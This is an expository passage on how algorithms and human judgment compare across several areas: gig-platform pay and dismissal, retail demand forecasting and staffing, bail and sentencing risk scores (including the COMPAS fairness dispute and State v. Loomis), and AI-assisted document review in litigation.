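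Pay can vary because trips differ in traffic, location and demand, so variation alone does not confirm the theory. Researchers would need to show that different drivers receive different offers for the same trip at the same moment, and that the differences depend on the drivers' past behaviour. In an experiment, they could ask a randomly chosen half of a group of drivers to refuse every offer below a set rate for a month. If the platform then offered those drivers more for similar trips than it offered the other half, it would be responding to what each driver will accept. Researchers could answer the question faster with the platform's own records of what goes into its pricing model.

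The evidence on whether Uber tailors pay to individual drivers is mixed so far. Binns and colleagues quote its chief executive telling investors that the company was focused on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on preferences and behaviour. But a model based on features such as distance and time of day explained 86 percent of the variation in pay in 2023, which limits how much can depend on the driver. The remaining 14 percent could still include sizeable differences between drivers on similar trips, and Uber could also send better-paid trips to particular drivers. Drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. This is the reverse of what the theory predicts, although accepting more trips also means less waiting.

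### Dismissal by software

Uber drivers brought one of the best-known cases about automated dismissal. The company had closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software detected what looked like fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the decisions, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review had been little more than symbolic. The court treated the dismissals as automated decisions and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how it had reached them.

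Even accurate software can dismiss many innocent people when few people are guilty. Suppose 100 of a platform's 10,000 drivers commit fraud, and the software flags 90 of them along with 1 percent of the honest drivers. Of the 189 drivers flagged, 99 are honest, which is more than half. If the platform closes their accounts automatically, it may not find out about these mistakes, a problem known as selective labels. It could estimate the error rate by investigating a random sample of flagged drivers before closing any accounts.

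Layoffs carry a different risk, because the employer ranks people who have done nothing wrong and the result depends on what goes into the ranking. In the July 2026 poll, 31 percent of managers who used AI for layoffs had it consider frequent sick days or medical leave. An employer can test for this by rerunning the ranking without that information and seeing whose place changes. It also has to decide beforehand who will answer for a mistake. In the OECD's survey, 28 percent of managers who used software to manage workers said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong.

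## Forecasting demand

A retailer can delegate its stock orders far more safely than its dismissals. It learns within days or weeks how much it sold, whereas it may wait a year to learn whether a new manager stays. It can measure its mistakes in money, and it places similar orders every week, so it soon has thousands of results to test a system against. Ordering stock also doesn't involve judging people. If the system orders too much, the store cuts the price and orders less next time.

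### From sales history to an order

The system starts with the sales history of each product in each store, and may add prices, holidays and planned promotions. From these it calculates a forecast distribution, which gives a probability for each level of demand instead of a single number. A formula uses the distribution to set an order quantity that balances the cost of ordering too much against the cost of ordering too little. The system then subtracts the stock already in the store or on its way, and sends the order to the supplier. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, describes a retail case in which automated buying systems use such forecasts to minimise expected cost. Planners may review only the exceptions, such as unusually large orders, in which case the system makes the final decision on every other order.

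Take a product that the store buys for $4, sells for $10 and clears for $2 if any are left over. A missed sale costs the store $6 and an unsold unit costs it $2. One more unit is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it, times 6, is greater than the chance of not selling it, times 2. That stops being true when the chance of selling it falls to 25 percent, so the order should cover demand 75 percent of the time:

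6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. It balances two kinds of error in the same way as the threshold for detaining a defendant.

If demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, it stays below 100 + 0.674 × 20 in 75 percent of cases, so the store should order about 113 units. Missed sales and leftovers will then cost the store about $51 per order on average, compared with about $64 if it ordered the expected 100.

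The mean, the standard deviation and the bell shape are predictions. The costs of ordering too few or too many units are matters of judgment, although the clearance price is partly a forecast too. This judgment is easy to overlook because the figures look like plain accounting, but it can change the order even when the forecast stays the same. For example, a customer who finds an empty shelf may do the rest of her shopping elsewhere. If the store puts that loss at another $4, it should cover demand 83 percent of the time and order about 119 units. If instead it leaves out that loss but has to throw leftovers away, an unsold unit costs $4, and the order falls to about 105.

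Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, describe a national retailer whose forecasters confused predicting demand with deciding how much to stock. When the software forecast demand of 500 units, for example, they might raise it to 550 to cover all but the most extreme demand, and still call the result a forecast. Judged as forecasts, their increases raised the average error from 32 to 65 percent. The forecasters had never worked out how often the retailer could accept running out of stock. A colleague who took 550 for the expected demand could then add a second safety margin.

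### When past sales mislead

Stores record sales rather than demand. When a product runs out, the records don't show how many more customers wanted it, a problem much like selective labels. The store that orders 113 units every time will sell about 97 on average, although mean demand is 100. A model that treats sales as demand will forecast too low, so the store will order less and run out more often. To prevent this, the store can record when each product ran out and treat sales in that period as a minimum estimate of demand. Customers may also buy a substitute, as Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems* points out, so the substitute's sales can overstate its normal demand.

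Bad data can spoil demand forecasts even for basic products. According to TheWrap, Amazon's system misjudged demand for white socks because the company's data contained 58,000 colour categories, many of them created by misspellings. The forecasts recovered after staff standardised the colours.

New products have no sales history, so a model has to use data from similar ones. Promotions cause jumps in demand that a model can't predict unless someone enters the plans, and a shock such as a pandemic may have no useful precedent. In these cases a person may have information that the model lacks. In the early days of Amazon's automation, for example, a manager could increase an order after a brand told the company about a coming marketing campaign (Los Angeles Times, 2018).

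### What happens when planners adjust forecasts

In practice, planners adjust many forecasts that are not exceptions. Fildes and Goodwin studied over 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain, which were a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. The food company's staff changed 91 percent of the forecasts that its expensive software produced. The retailer's four forecasters changed only about 8 percent, but they had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took up about 80 hours of managers' time. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes such meetings, where staff from departments such as marketing, sales and production considered the software's forecast alongside promotion plans and weather forecasts, then agreed on a final figure.

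All this work cut the three manufacturers' average error by just 3.6 percentage points. Lowering forecasts helped far more than raising them, and Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the error would have fallen by over 20 points if staff had only lowered them. More than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction, as when planners raise a forecast from 600 to 650 and customers buy 580. The most likely cause is optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage.

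*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that large changes to forecasts helped more than small ones, which often made the forecasts less accurate. This is probably because people want a good reason before they risk a big change.

Later data are no more favorable to planners who adjust an algorithm's forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. They found little evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and planners seemed instead to react to irrelevant cues. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias did improve them, so a company may be able to keep its planners' knowledge and remove some of their optimism.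 To do this, it first needs a record of each change and the reason for it. Fildes and Goodwin cite a survey in which 69 percent of companies said they kept such a record, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

### Merchants' overrides and profit

A more accurate forecast is useful only if it leads to better orders. Two field experiments at car-parts retailers measured profit directly. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a tool that flagged parts for removal from particular stores. Merchants, the staff who manage the product range, could choose to keep a flagged part. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the tool's recommendations in a random 15 percent of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

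The merchants' overrides of the tool reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. They raised profit on parts whose sales were still growing but lowered it on mature and declining ones. One plausible reason is that a part for a recent car has a short sales history, and merchants may realise that many more of those cars will soon need repairs. For an old part, the tool has years of sales data.

In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report the opposite overall result. Merchants could change the demand forecast before it went into an inventory algorithm, and profit was 4.92 percent higher on average than when the retailer relied on automation alone.

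The two results are compatible if merchants are better at predicting demand than at weighing it against the cost of holding stock. Letting them change the forecast resembles Grove and Meehl's advice to put a skilled observer's rating into the formula. But the two experiments covered different products, and neither compared the two kinds of override directly. A retailer could compare them by randomly assigning some products to each kind.

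The gains in the 2025 experiment, which covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, were very uneven. About two-thirds came from the tenth of products that had earned the most gross margin the year before, while overrides lowered profit on some of the products that had earned little. Kesavan and colleagues estimate that the gain would have been about 7 percent larger if merchants had been allowed to adjust only the top 30 percent of products instead of all of them. Merchants would also have had far fewer forecasts to review.

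The merchants' changes raised profit more on products from large suppliers than on products from small ones, but did not measurably improve accuracy for either group.

Kesavan and colleagues also work out when an adjustment makes a forecast more accurate. Call the error in the model's forecast ε and the change a person makes η. The variance of the error after the change is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 × cov(ε, η)

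Leaving bias aside, the change helps only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ × var(η). People must lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low reliably enough to make up for the noise they add. The merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance of the error but removed 2 × 2,065, a net reduction of about 1,770. A planner who changed the store's forecasts at random, with a standard deviation of 10, would raise the variance of the error from 400 to 500. This helps explain why habitual small changes can do harm even when they are unbiased.

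### Automatic ordering at Amazon and Walmart

Around 2014 Amazon made buying fully automatic for some categories of products, so staff could no longer overrule the algorithms. By its own account in Amazon Science, the company first ran randomised trials lasting several months, in which algorithms managed some products and staff managed others in the traditional way. Staff could overrule the algorithms during the trials but seldom did. Amazon reports that products were in stock more often and costs fell, but it gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge the size of the gain. The same order of steps would suit a smaller retailer, which can run a trial with overrides allowed before deciding whether to remove them.

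Amazon is now too large for people to check every forecast. Its models process over 400 million items, according to AWS. At one second per item, a person working day and night would need more than 12 years to check them all once.

Automation on this scale also affects independent sellers who store goods in Amazon's warehouses. They ask why they have more inventory or why their products are in stock less often, and an Amazon executive says each such question takes hundreds of hours of staff time to answer. For a small business that depends on those sales, the ordering system carries somewhat more risk than the soup example suggests.

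Walmart (2025) describes a system in Mexico called Self-Healing Inventory, which detects overstocks and automatically sends the goods to stores that need them. The company says the system has saved it more than $55 million, but doesn't say over what period or compared with what. A Walmart executive told Supply Chain Dive that forecasting tools can also adjust deliveries when demand surges. Adjusting deliveries is useful if the surge lasts, but a single bulk purchase can look much the same at first, so a retailer might cap how much the system can order before a person reviews it.

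LLM agents can now also place orders. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* tested them in a simulated beer supply chain and found only a weak link between an agent's autonomy and its firm's costs. More autonomy helped firms near the start of the chain and harmed those nearer the customer, such as retailers. This is only a simulation, but it suggests that an arrangement that works for a retailer's suppliers may not work for its stores.

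### From forecasts to staff schedules

A store also uses its demand forecast to decide how many people should work each shift. The arithmetic is the same as for stock, but an error can harm the staff as well as the store.

Suppose a store expects to need 100 hours of work on a given day, with a standard deviation of 20. Each hour it is short costs it $45 in lost profit, and each unneeded hour costs it $15 in wages. The ratio is again 0.75, so it should schedule about 113 hours. If the store can cancel shifts at the last minute without pay, an unneeded hour costs it almost nothing, and under the formula it should cover nearly every possible level of demand. To cover 99 percent, it would schedule about 147 hours and cancel 47 of them on an average day. Workers would have kept those 47 hours free, and perhaps paid for childcare, without earning anything for them. This may happen even when the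 forecast is excellent and the schedule profitable, because the formula includes only the store's costs. If the store had to pay half the wage for cancelled hours, it would schedule about 121 hours.

The best recent evidence on staffing software comes from Amazon's warehouses and concerns which jobs people do, not how many hours they get. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, a July 2026 article based on reporting by Business Insider, describes software that calculates staffing needs and recommends moving workers between areas. Some managers asked engineers to switch it off, complaining that it took people away after brief dips in package numbers, left some workers idle while its systems synchronised, and ignored differences in what each person could physically do. Amazon replied that it was testing the technology at a small number of American sites and that managers still made the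 final staffing decisions. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that Amazon spokespeople also said the complaints reflected the experience of only a few managers.

Internal documents show that Amazon planned to enforce the software's decisions more strictly in 2026. According to one, the company could not otherwise meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy. This reasoning has some merit, because when a manager overrides a recommendation, nobody sees how it would have worked out. But Amazon could measure accuracy without ending overrides everywhere. It could follow the software on a random share of shifts, as the car-parts retailer did in 15 percent of stores, and let managers decide on the rest. Any employer that runs such a trial on schedules should also record how many hours each worker lost to cancellations and how much their weekly pay varied,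 because sales and labour costs don't measure either.

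## Predicting risk in bail, sentencing and parole

Judges and parole boards use risk scores at three points. Before trial, a judge decides whether to release the defendant and on what terms. At sentencing, a judge may consider the risk of a new crime when choosing between prison and probation. Later, a parole board decides whether a prisoner can leave early. At each point, the score is advice and a person makes the decision. The predictions are hard to check, because a court that jails a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have come back for it.

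### From a criminal record to a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the best-known American bail tools. Arnold Ventures, a foundation, paid for its development, and over 40 jurisdictions have adopted it, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. It uses nine facts: the defendant's age and eight items about charges and criminal history. It does not use race or gender. Its developers seem to have fitted a standard statistical model to past cases and rounded the weights to whole numbers so that a clerk can add them up.

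The PSA's formula is public, and the part that predicts missed court dates uses only four facts. A defendant gets one point for a charge that was already pending, one for any earlier conviction, and one for a missed court date more than two years ago. A single missed date in the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four. Someone with a pending charge, a conviction and one recent missed date has 4 of the 7 possible points, which a table converts into a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. The PSA scores the risk of a new arrest in a similar way and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

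A second set of rules, which each jurisdiction writes for itself, turns the scores into a recommendation, such as release without bail or release with supervision. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them, as *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* describes. Whoever writes the local rules sets the threshold, and so weighs the two kinds of error in advance.

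COMPAS, which the company Equivant (formerly Northpointe) sells to courts and prison services, is harder to inspect. It scores risk from 1 to 10 and groups the scores into low, medium and high. *Psychological AI* says that the tool uses more than 130 variables, all undisclosed, and that courts have consulted it for over a million defendants. Equivant documents little of the method. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum.

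Most tools in use are equally simple, although people call them AI in public debate. The only advanced machine learning system that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found in use makes forecasts for Pennsylvania's parole board. More complex models may not do much better here. They work best with text, images and other rich data, while courts usually give their tools a short list of facts such as age and past convictions.

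Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also collect the AUCs that earlier reviews reported.

| Tools reviewed | Range of AUCs |
|---|---|
| Six bail tools, including the PSA and COMPAS | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Nine sentencing tools, all studies | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| Nine sentencing tools, studies of more than 500 people | 0.57 to 0.75 |

Given one defendant who will miss court and one who won't, a typical bail tool correctly identifies which is which about two times in three. That is useful, but it leaves many errors. The lowest figure, 0.42, is below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that we can't tell from the evidence which tool is most reliable or how well any of them would work in a new place. A court therefore has to test a tool on its own cases. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) reports such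 a test and recommends limiting the use of the scores that predict missed court dates.

*Psychological AI* argues that COMPAS predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. The comparison probably overstates the workers' ability. In the experiment that produced the best human results, participants learned after each guess whether they had been right. People did considerably worse in experiments without this feedback, and judges don't get it either.

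### What a model might have achieved in New York

The strongest evidence that a model could beat judges comes from New York City. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used records of people arrested there between 2008 and 2013 to train a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The main outcome it predicted was failure to appear in court, which they count as a crime.

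Judges released 48.5 percent of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, and more than half of those released missed court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released people with a 75 percent risk nearly as often as people with a 48 percent risk. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest. The current charge seems to have misled judges, since they tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people with a serious charge as dangerous.

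To estimate what the model would have done instead, Kleinberg and colleagues had to deal with selective labels, the problem that outcomes are known only for defendants whom judges released. New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges should see similar defendants. The researchers took the defendants released by lenient judges, had the model choose which of them to jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

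It remains uncertain how the people whom even lenient judges jailed, but the model would release, would have behaved. If they would have behaved like released defendants with the same records, the model could have cut crime by 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed 41.9 percent fewer people without more crime. If, in the worst case, every jailed defendant would have offended, the model could still have cut crime by 14.4 percent or jailed 18.5 percent fewer people. Racial disparities in jailing could have fallen at the same time.

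The estimates also assume that the judges were trying to limit the same risk that the model predicts. This is more plausible in New York, where the law told judges to consider only the risk of flight. A judge who also wanted to spare a defendant's job or family might have released someone despite the risk, but the gains held up when the analysis accounted for employment and marital status. The simulation also assumes that judges never overrule the model.

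The economist Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges with a model only where they made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Replacing judges everywhere was better or worse depending on how one weighs the two kinds of error.

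### The trial in Dane County

Harvard's Access to Justice Lab tested the PSA in real bail hearings in Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Judges received the PSA printout only in even-numbered cases. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added information about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. The judge then chose between cash bail, where the defendant deposits money to be released, and a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return.

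Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 people, about 40 percent of the cases. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation 70 percent of the time without the printout and 75.5 percent of the time with it, so the advice changed roughly one decision in 18. The share of wrong decisions stayed about the same.

In the cases without a printout, the judge required cash bail 25 percent of the time, while the PSA would have recommended it 36 percent of the time. Letting the PSA decide alone would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have done nothing wrong if released, especially non-white defendants.

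Whether that makes the PSA worse overall depends on how much weight each error gets. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if a needless bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release. For violent crime, they favour the judge if it is more than 0.35 times as bad. Below these thresholds, the data don't clearly favour either. They don't favour the PSA alone at any weight ratio from 0.01 to 100.

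Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave an LLM, Llama 3, the facts the PSA uses and asked it to decide whether to impose cash bail and give reasons. It too was harsher than the judge and made more mistakes overall. This is little evidence of what current LLMs could do, because Llama 3 is now an old model and had no access to the police officer's account or the hearing. It was also instructed to impose bail if the risks were "too high" without a definition of "too high", so it had to choose its own threshold.

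*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for the whole trial. The PSA influenced decisions, especially at high scores. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the judge saw the PSA, compared with 58 percent when the judge didn't. But 28 percent of all defendants in the PSA group were accused of a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27 percent in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial disparities didn't measurably change either.

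### Why New York and Dane County differ

The two results are compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated what would happen if a model made the decisions, and the trial measured what happened when judges received the PSA's advice. Judges' freedom to ignore that advice explains only part of the difference, since the PSA would apparently have done worse than the judge if it had decided alone.

The tools also differed in that the New York model learned from many local cases, while the PSA gives nine facts the same weights in every jurisdiction. In Dane County, Griffin and colleagues found that defendants the PSA rated as high risk for missing court missed it only a little more often than those it rated as low risk.

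The studies also differ in how much the decision can affect behaviour, which limits how much even a perfect prediction can improve it. Kleinberg and colleagues treated the decision as a choice between jail and release, and someone in jail can't miss court. In Dane County the choice was between requiring a deposit and accepting a promise, and some defendants paid the deposit and went home. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would behave well under one condition and badly under the other. In 1,000 cases, the PSA would change about 56 decisions. If these defendants were spread evenly across the cases, only about three of those changes would affect behaviour.

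Risk scores don't measure that difference. Suppose two defendants have the same risk score, a 0.35 probability of missing court if released on a promise. Cash bail would lower the probability to 0.05 for the first, who can borrow the money and would hate to lose it, but leave it at 0.35 for the second. If imposing bail counts as a harm of 1 and a missed date as a harm of 4, bail for the first defendant prevents an expected harm of 0.30 × 4 = 1.2, so it is worth imposing. Bail for the second does the same harm of 1 without making a missed date less likely. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose scores that take account of what would happen under each possible decision, but they have not yet built one for courts to use.

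Their paper also reports on a second trial, in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The judges were harsher than the PSA, which recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. Judges who didn't see the recommendation released 18 percent of defendants without bail, and judges who did released 24 percent. Whether this is an improvement again depends on values. The more harm a court thinks cash bail does, the more the Utah data favour decisions made with the PSA. A court considering the tool should first find out how its own judges decide, since the same advice may push one court towards bail and another away from it.

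### What judges do with the scores

In 2011 Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions. The economist Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. Judges set bail quite differently at first, but pretrial releases rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes also rose. Kentucky therefore fell short of what supporters of risk scores had hoped for, which was fewer people in jail with no loss of public safety.

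The Kentucky law also made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. The economist Alex Albright found that judges departed from the default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores, especially at moderate risk. Part of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties changed their practice more than judges elsewhere. Stevenson, by contrast, found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for regional trends. The two findings differ partly because Albright looked at the first bail decision and Stevenson looked at who stayed in jail.

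In later work, Albright compared cases in which the predictions stayed the same but the recommendations changed, and found that changing the recommendation was enough to affect judges' decisions. A court that wants to inform its judges without steering them could show them the probability and leave out the recommendation.

Virginia introduced a sentencing tool that recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found judges often departed from its advice, and that these departures varied with the offender's age, job, marital status and race. Some of the departures may be defensible. Young people reoffend more, but many judges are lenient with them because they consider the young less to blame. The longer sentences that Black offenders received are harder to defend. The tool's influence also faded over time, which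 is evidence against the fear that judges will rely on such tools more and more.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90 percent of judges did worse than a bail tool when they overrode it. Most of those judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10 percent did better than the tool.

The researchers collected extra details from case reports to find out what the better judges knew. These details helped a model predict the better judges' decisions, which suggests that those judges were using them. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which doesn't predict misconduct particularly well. The study included only 62 judges,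 so these patterns are suggestive at best. They suggest that extra information helps only judges who can tell which of it matters. A court can't identify those judges unless it records overrides and what happened afterwards.

Results from Pennsylvania's parole board are more encouraging. The criminologist Richard Berk found that risk forecasts hardly changed the share of prisoners the board released, but did change which ones it released, and that rearrests seem to have fallen. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed to the fall. A review of 22 studies found small reductions in jailing and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

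### The dispute over COMPAS and race

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, 45 percent of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe replied that a score meant much the same for both groups, since about 60 percent of defendants with medium or high scores were rearrested in each group.

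Both statements were true, but they used different definitions of fairness. These definitions conflict whenever the base rate (the share of people who are rearrested) differs between groups. For example, a tool might flag people as high risk in two groups, with a base rate of 50 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B. In each group, 60 percent of the people it flags are rearrested (its precision), and it flags 60 percent of those who will be rearrested (its detection rate).

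| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 200 | 120 |
| Precision | 300 of 500 = 60% | 180 of 300 = 60% |
| Detection rate | 300 of 500 = 60% | 180 of 300 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 120 of 700 = 17% |

An innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in group B. The general formula, with b for the base rate, is

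false positive rate = detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision × b / (1 − b)

If the detection rate and precision are the same for both groups, only the last term can differ. It is 1 for group A and 0.43 for group B. No change to the software can remove the gap without changing at least one of the other figures.

Suppose the court requires a false positive rate of 17 percent in both groups. The tool can then wrongly flag only 86 people in group A. If it still identifies 300 of those who will be rearrested, 78 percent of its flags in group A are correct, compared with 60 percent in group B, so a flag no longer indicates the same chance of rearrest in both groups. Achieving this would also require a more accurate tool. With the existing one, the court would have to raise the threshold for group A and miss more of the people who will be rearrested.

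A court that applies one risk threshold to everybody treats people with equal risk equally, but usually produces different false positive rates for different groups. Separate thresholds can equalise those rates, but the court may then jail someone from one group and release someone from another who is more likely to offend. Choosing between one threshold and separate thresholds is a matter of judgment.

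Better data could show whether the base rates are right. An arrest depends on the police as well as the person arrested. If officers patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, the patrols explain some of its higher rearrest rate, and a tool that looks equally precise for both groups overstates the risk in group A. Missed court dates are a safer outcome to predict because they depend much less on where police patrol.

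A review of 11 studies found that bail tools mostly predicted about equally well across racial groups, though three studies found they did worse for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that this research mainly uses the kind of measure Northpointe used, and that the kind ProPublica used might have led to a different conclusion. A court should ask the vendor for both measures, along with the base rates.

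### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on risk scores also concerns COMPAS. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison.

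Loomis argued that the sentence violated his right to due process because he couldn't check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret, the score described groups instead of him as an individual, and it took his gender into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score, and that the judge had other information about him. On gender, the court accepted that men and women reoffend at different rates and that a tool that ignored this would be less accurate. Leaving gender out can harm women, because a tool that treats them like men may overestimate their risk.

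However, the court limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. They may consider a score when deciding, for example, whether a low-risk offender could serve a sentence outside prison. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

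Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings that

- the company treats its method as a trade secret, so it doesn't disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores
- the scores rest on group data and can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk
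- the tool compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin
- its developers designed it for prison and probation services to use in decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing

A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful but not how much to discount the score. A judge who sees that an offender scored 8 out of 10 still doesn't know how many Wisconsin offenders with that score went on to commit another crime. The requirement to name other factors is also easy to meet, since a judge swayed by the score can usually cite a serious charge or a past conviction as well.

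## Sorting and testing evidence

Besides using risk scores to estimate what a defendant will do next, lawyers and judges use AI to work out what has already happened. It finds documents that matter to a lawsuit, summarises long records for judges, and produces evidence such as DNA matches, face matches and crash reconstructions. When AI is used to find or summarise documents, the main danger is that the person deciding never sees something important. When it produces evidence, a wrong result can place an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

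### Finding the relevant documents

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a stage called discovery. A company may hold millions of emails, so its lawyers use technology-assisted review, which has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The lawyers read a random sample to estimate how many relevant documents there are.
2. **Train or prompt.** With a scoring model, they label documents as relevant or irrelevant and the model learns from the labels. With an LLM, they write instructions on what counts as relevant and revise them after a trial run.
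3. **Rank.** The software scores every document or sorts it into a category such as "marginal".
4. **Stop.** The lawyers decide how far down the ranking to go.
5. **Check.** They read a random sample of the documents left out.

Suppose 2,000 of a company's 100,000 documents are relevant. The tool returns 2,500 documents, of which 1,600 are relevant. Its recall (called the detection rate in the COMPAS example) is 1,600 of the 2,000 relevant documents, or 80 percent. Its precision is 1,600 of the 2,500 returned, or 64 percent.

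The 97,500 documents left out include 400 relevant ones, so a check sample of 1,500 should contain about six. But a sample with six relevant documents is compatible with anything from about 140 to 850 among all those left out, so the lawyers can say only that recall is probably between 65 and 92 percent.

Some common rules for stopping are cruder than this. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399, a sample size that gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points. Under one rule, lawyers stop after reading 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant one found, which is 4,319 if they have found 1,600. Under another, they stop if the check sample contains no relevant documents. Otherwise, they add the sample to the training data, continue the review and test again. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021)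 cites an analysis of how this rule fails when lawyers repeat it, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. With 400 relevant documents still in the pile, a sample of 300 has a 29 percent chance of containing none. If retraining hardly improves the tool, the chance of passing within three attempts is 64 percent.

### An LLM against a review team

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison between Relativity aiR, an LLM tool, and 24 human reviewers working with an older scoring model. Both reviewed 45,004 documents from an opioid company's archive. To be relevant, a document had to bear on whether the company had obeyed federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so mentioning opioids was not enough. An expert who hadn't seen either set of results read 1,000 documents chosen at random and judged 73 relevant. *Results Are In*, a post on the tool vendor's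 blog by Keeling, one of the researchers, gives the main results.

| Measure | LLM tool | Review team |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Relevant share of the documents left out | 1% | 3% |
| Hours of human work | 18 | 1,123 |

Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the review team's own check had put its recall at 100 percent. When reviewers wrongly rejected a relevant document, it dropped out of the results and went back into the training data, and the standard check couldn't detect the mistake. A check should therefore sample everything that won't be handed over, including documents that reviewers have read and rejected.

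In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalyzed the results and found that the older model had given the reviewers about 71 of the 73 relevant documents, but they accepted only 47. The headline comparison is therefore between an LLM that made the final decision and a model whose selections people could reject. The LLM's recall would have been 59.5 percent if the same reviewers had also filtered its selections. Without the reviewers, the older model's recall would have been 97 percent, but only because it selected about three-quarters of the collection.

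Cormack and Grossman conclude that the LLM tool and the managed review were comparable. They report that their own rival method did as well as the LLM after learning from 2,000 of the reviewers' labels. At the review team's pace, labelling that many documents would take roughly 50 to 65 hours, so most of the labour saving doesn't require an LLM. The case study covers only one legal matter, and Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential.

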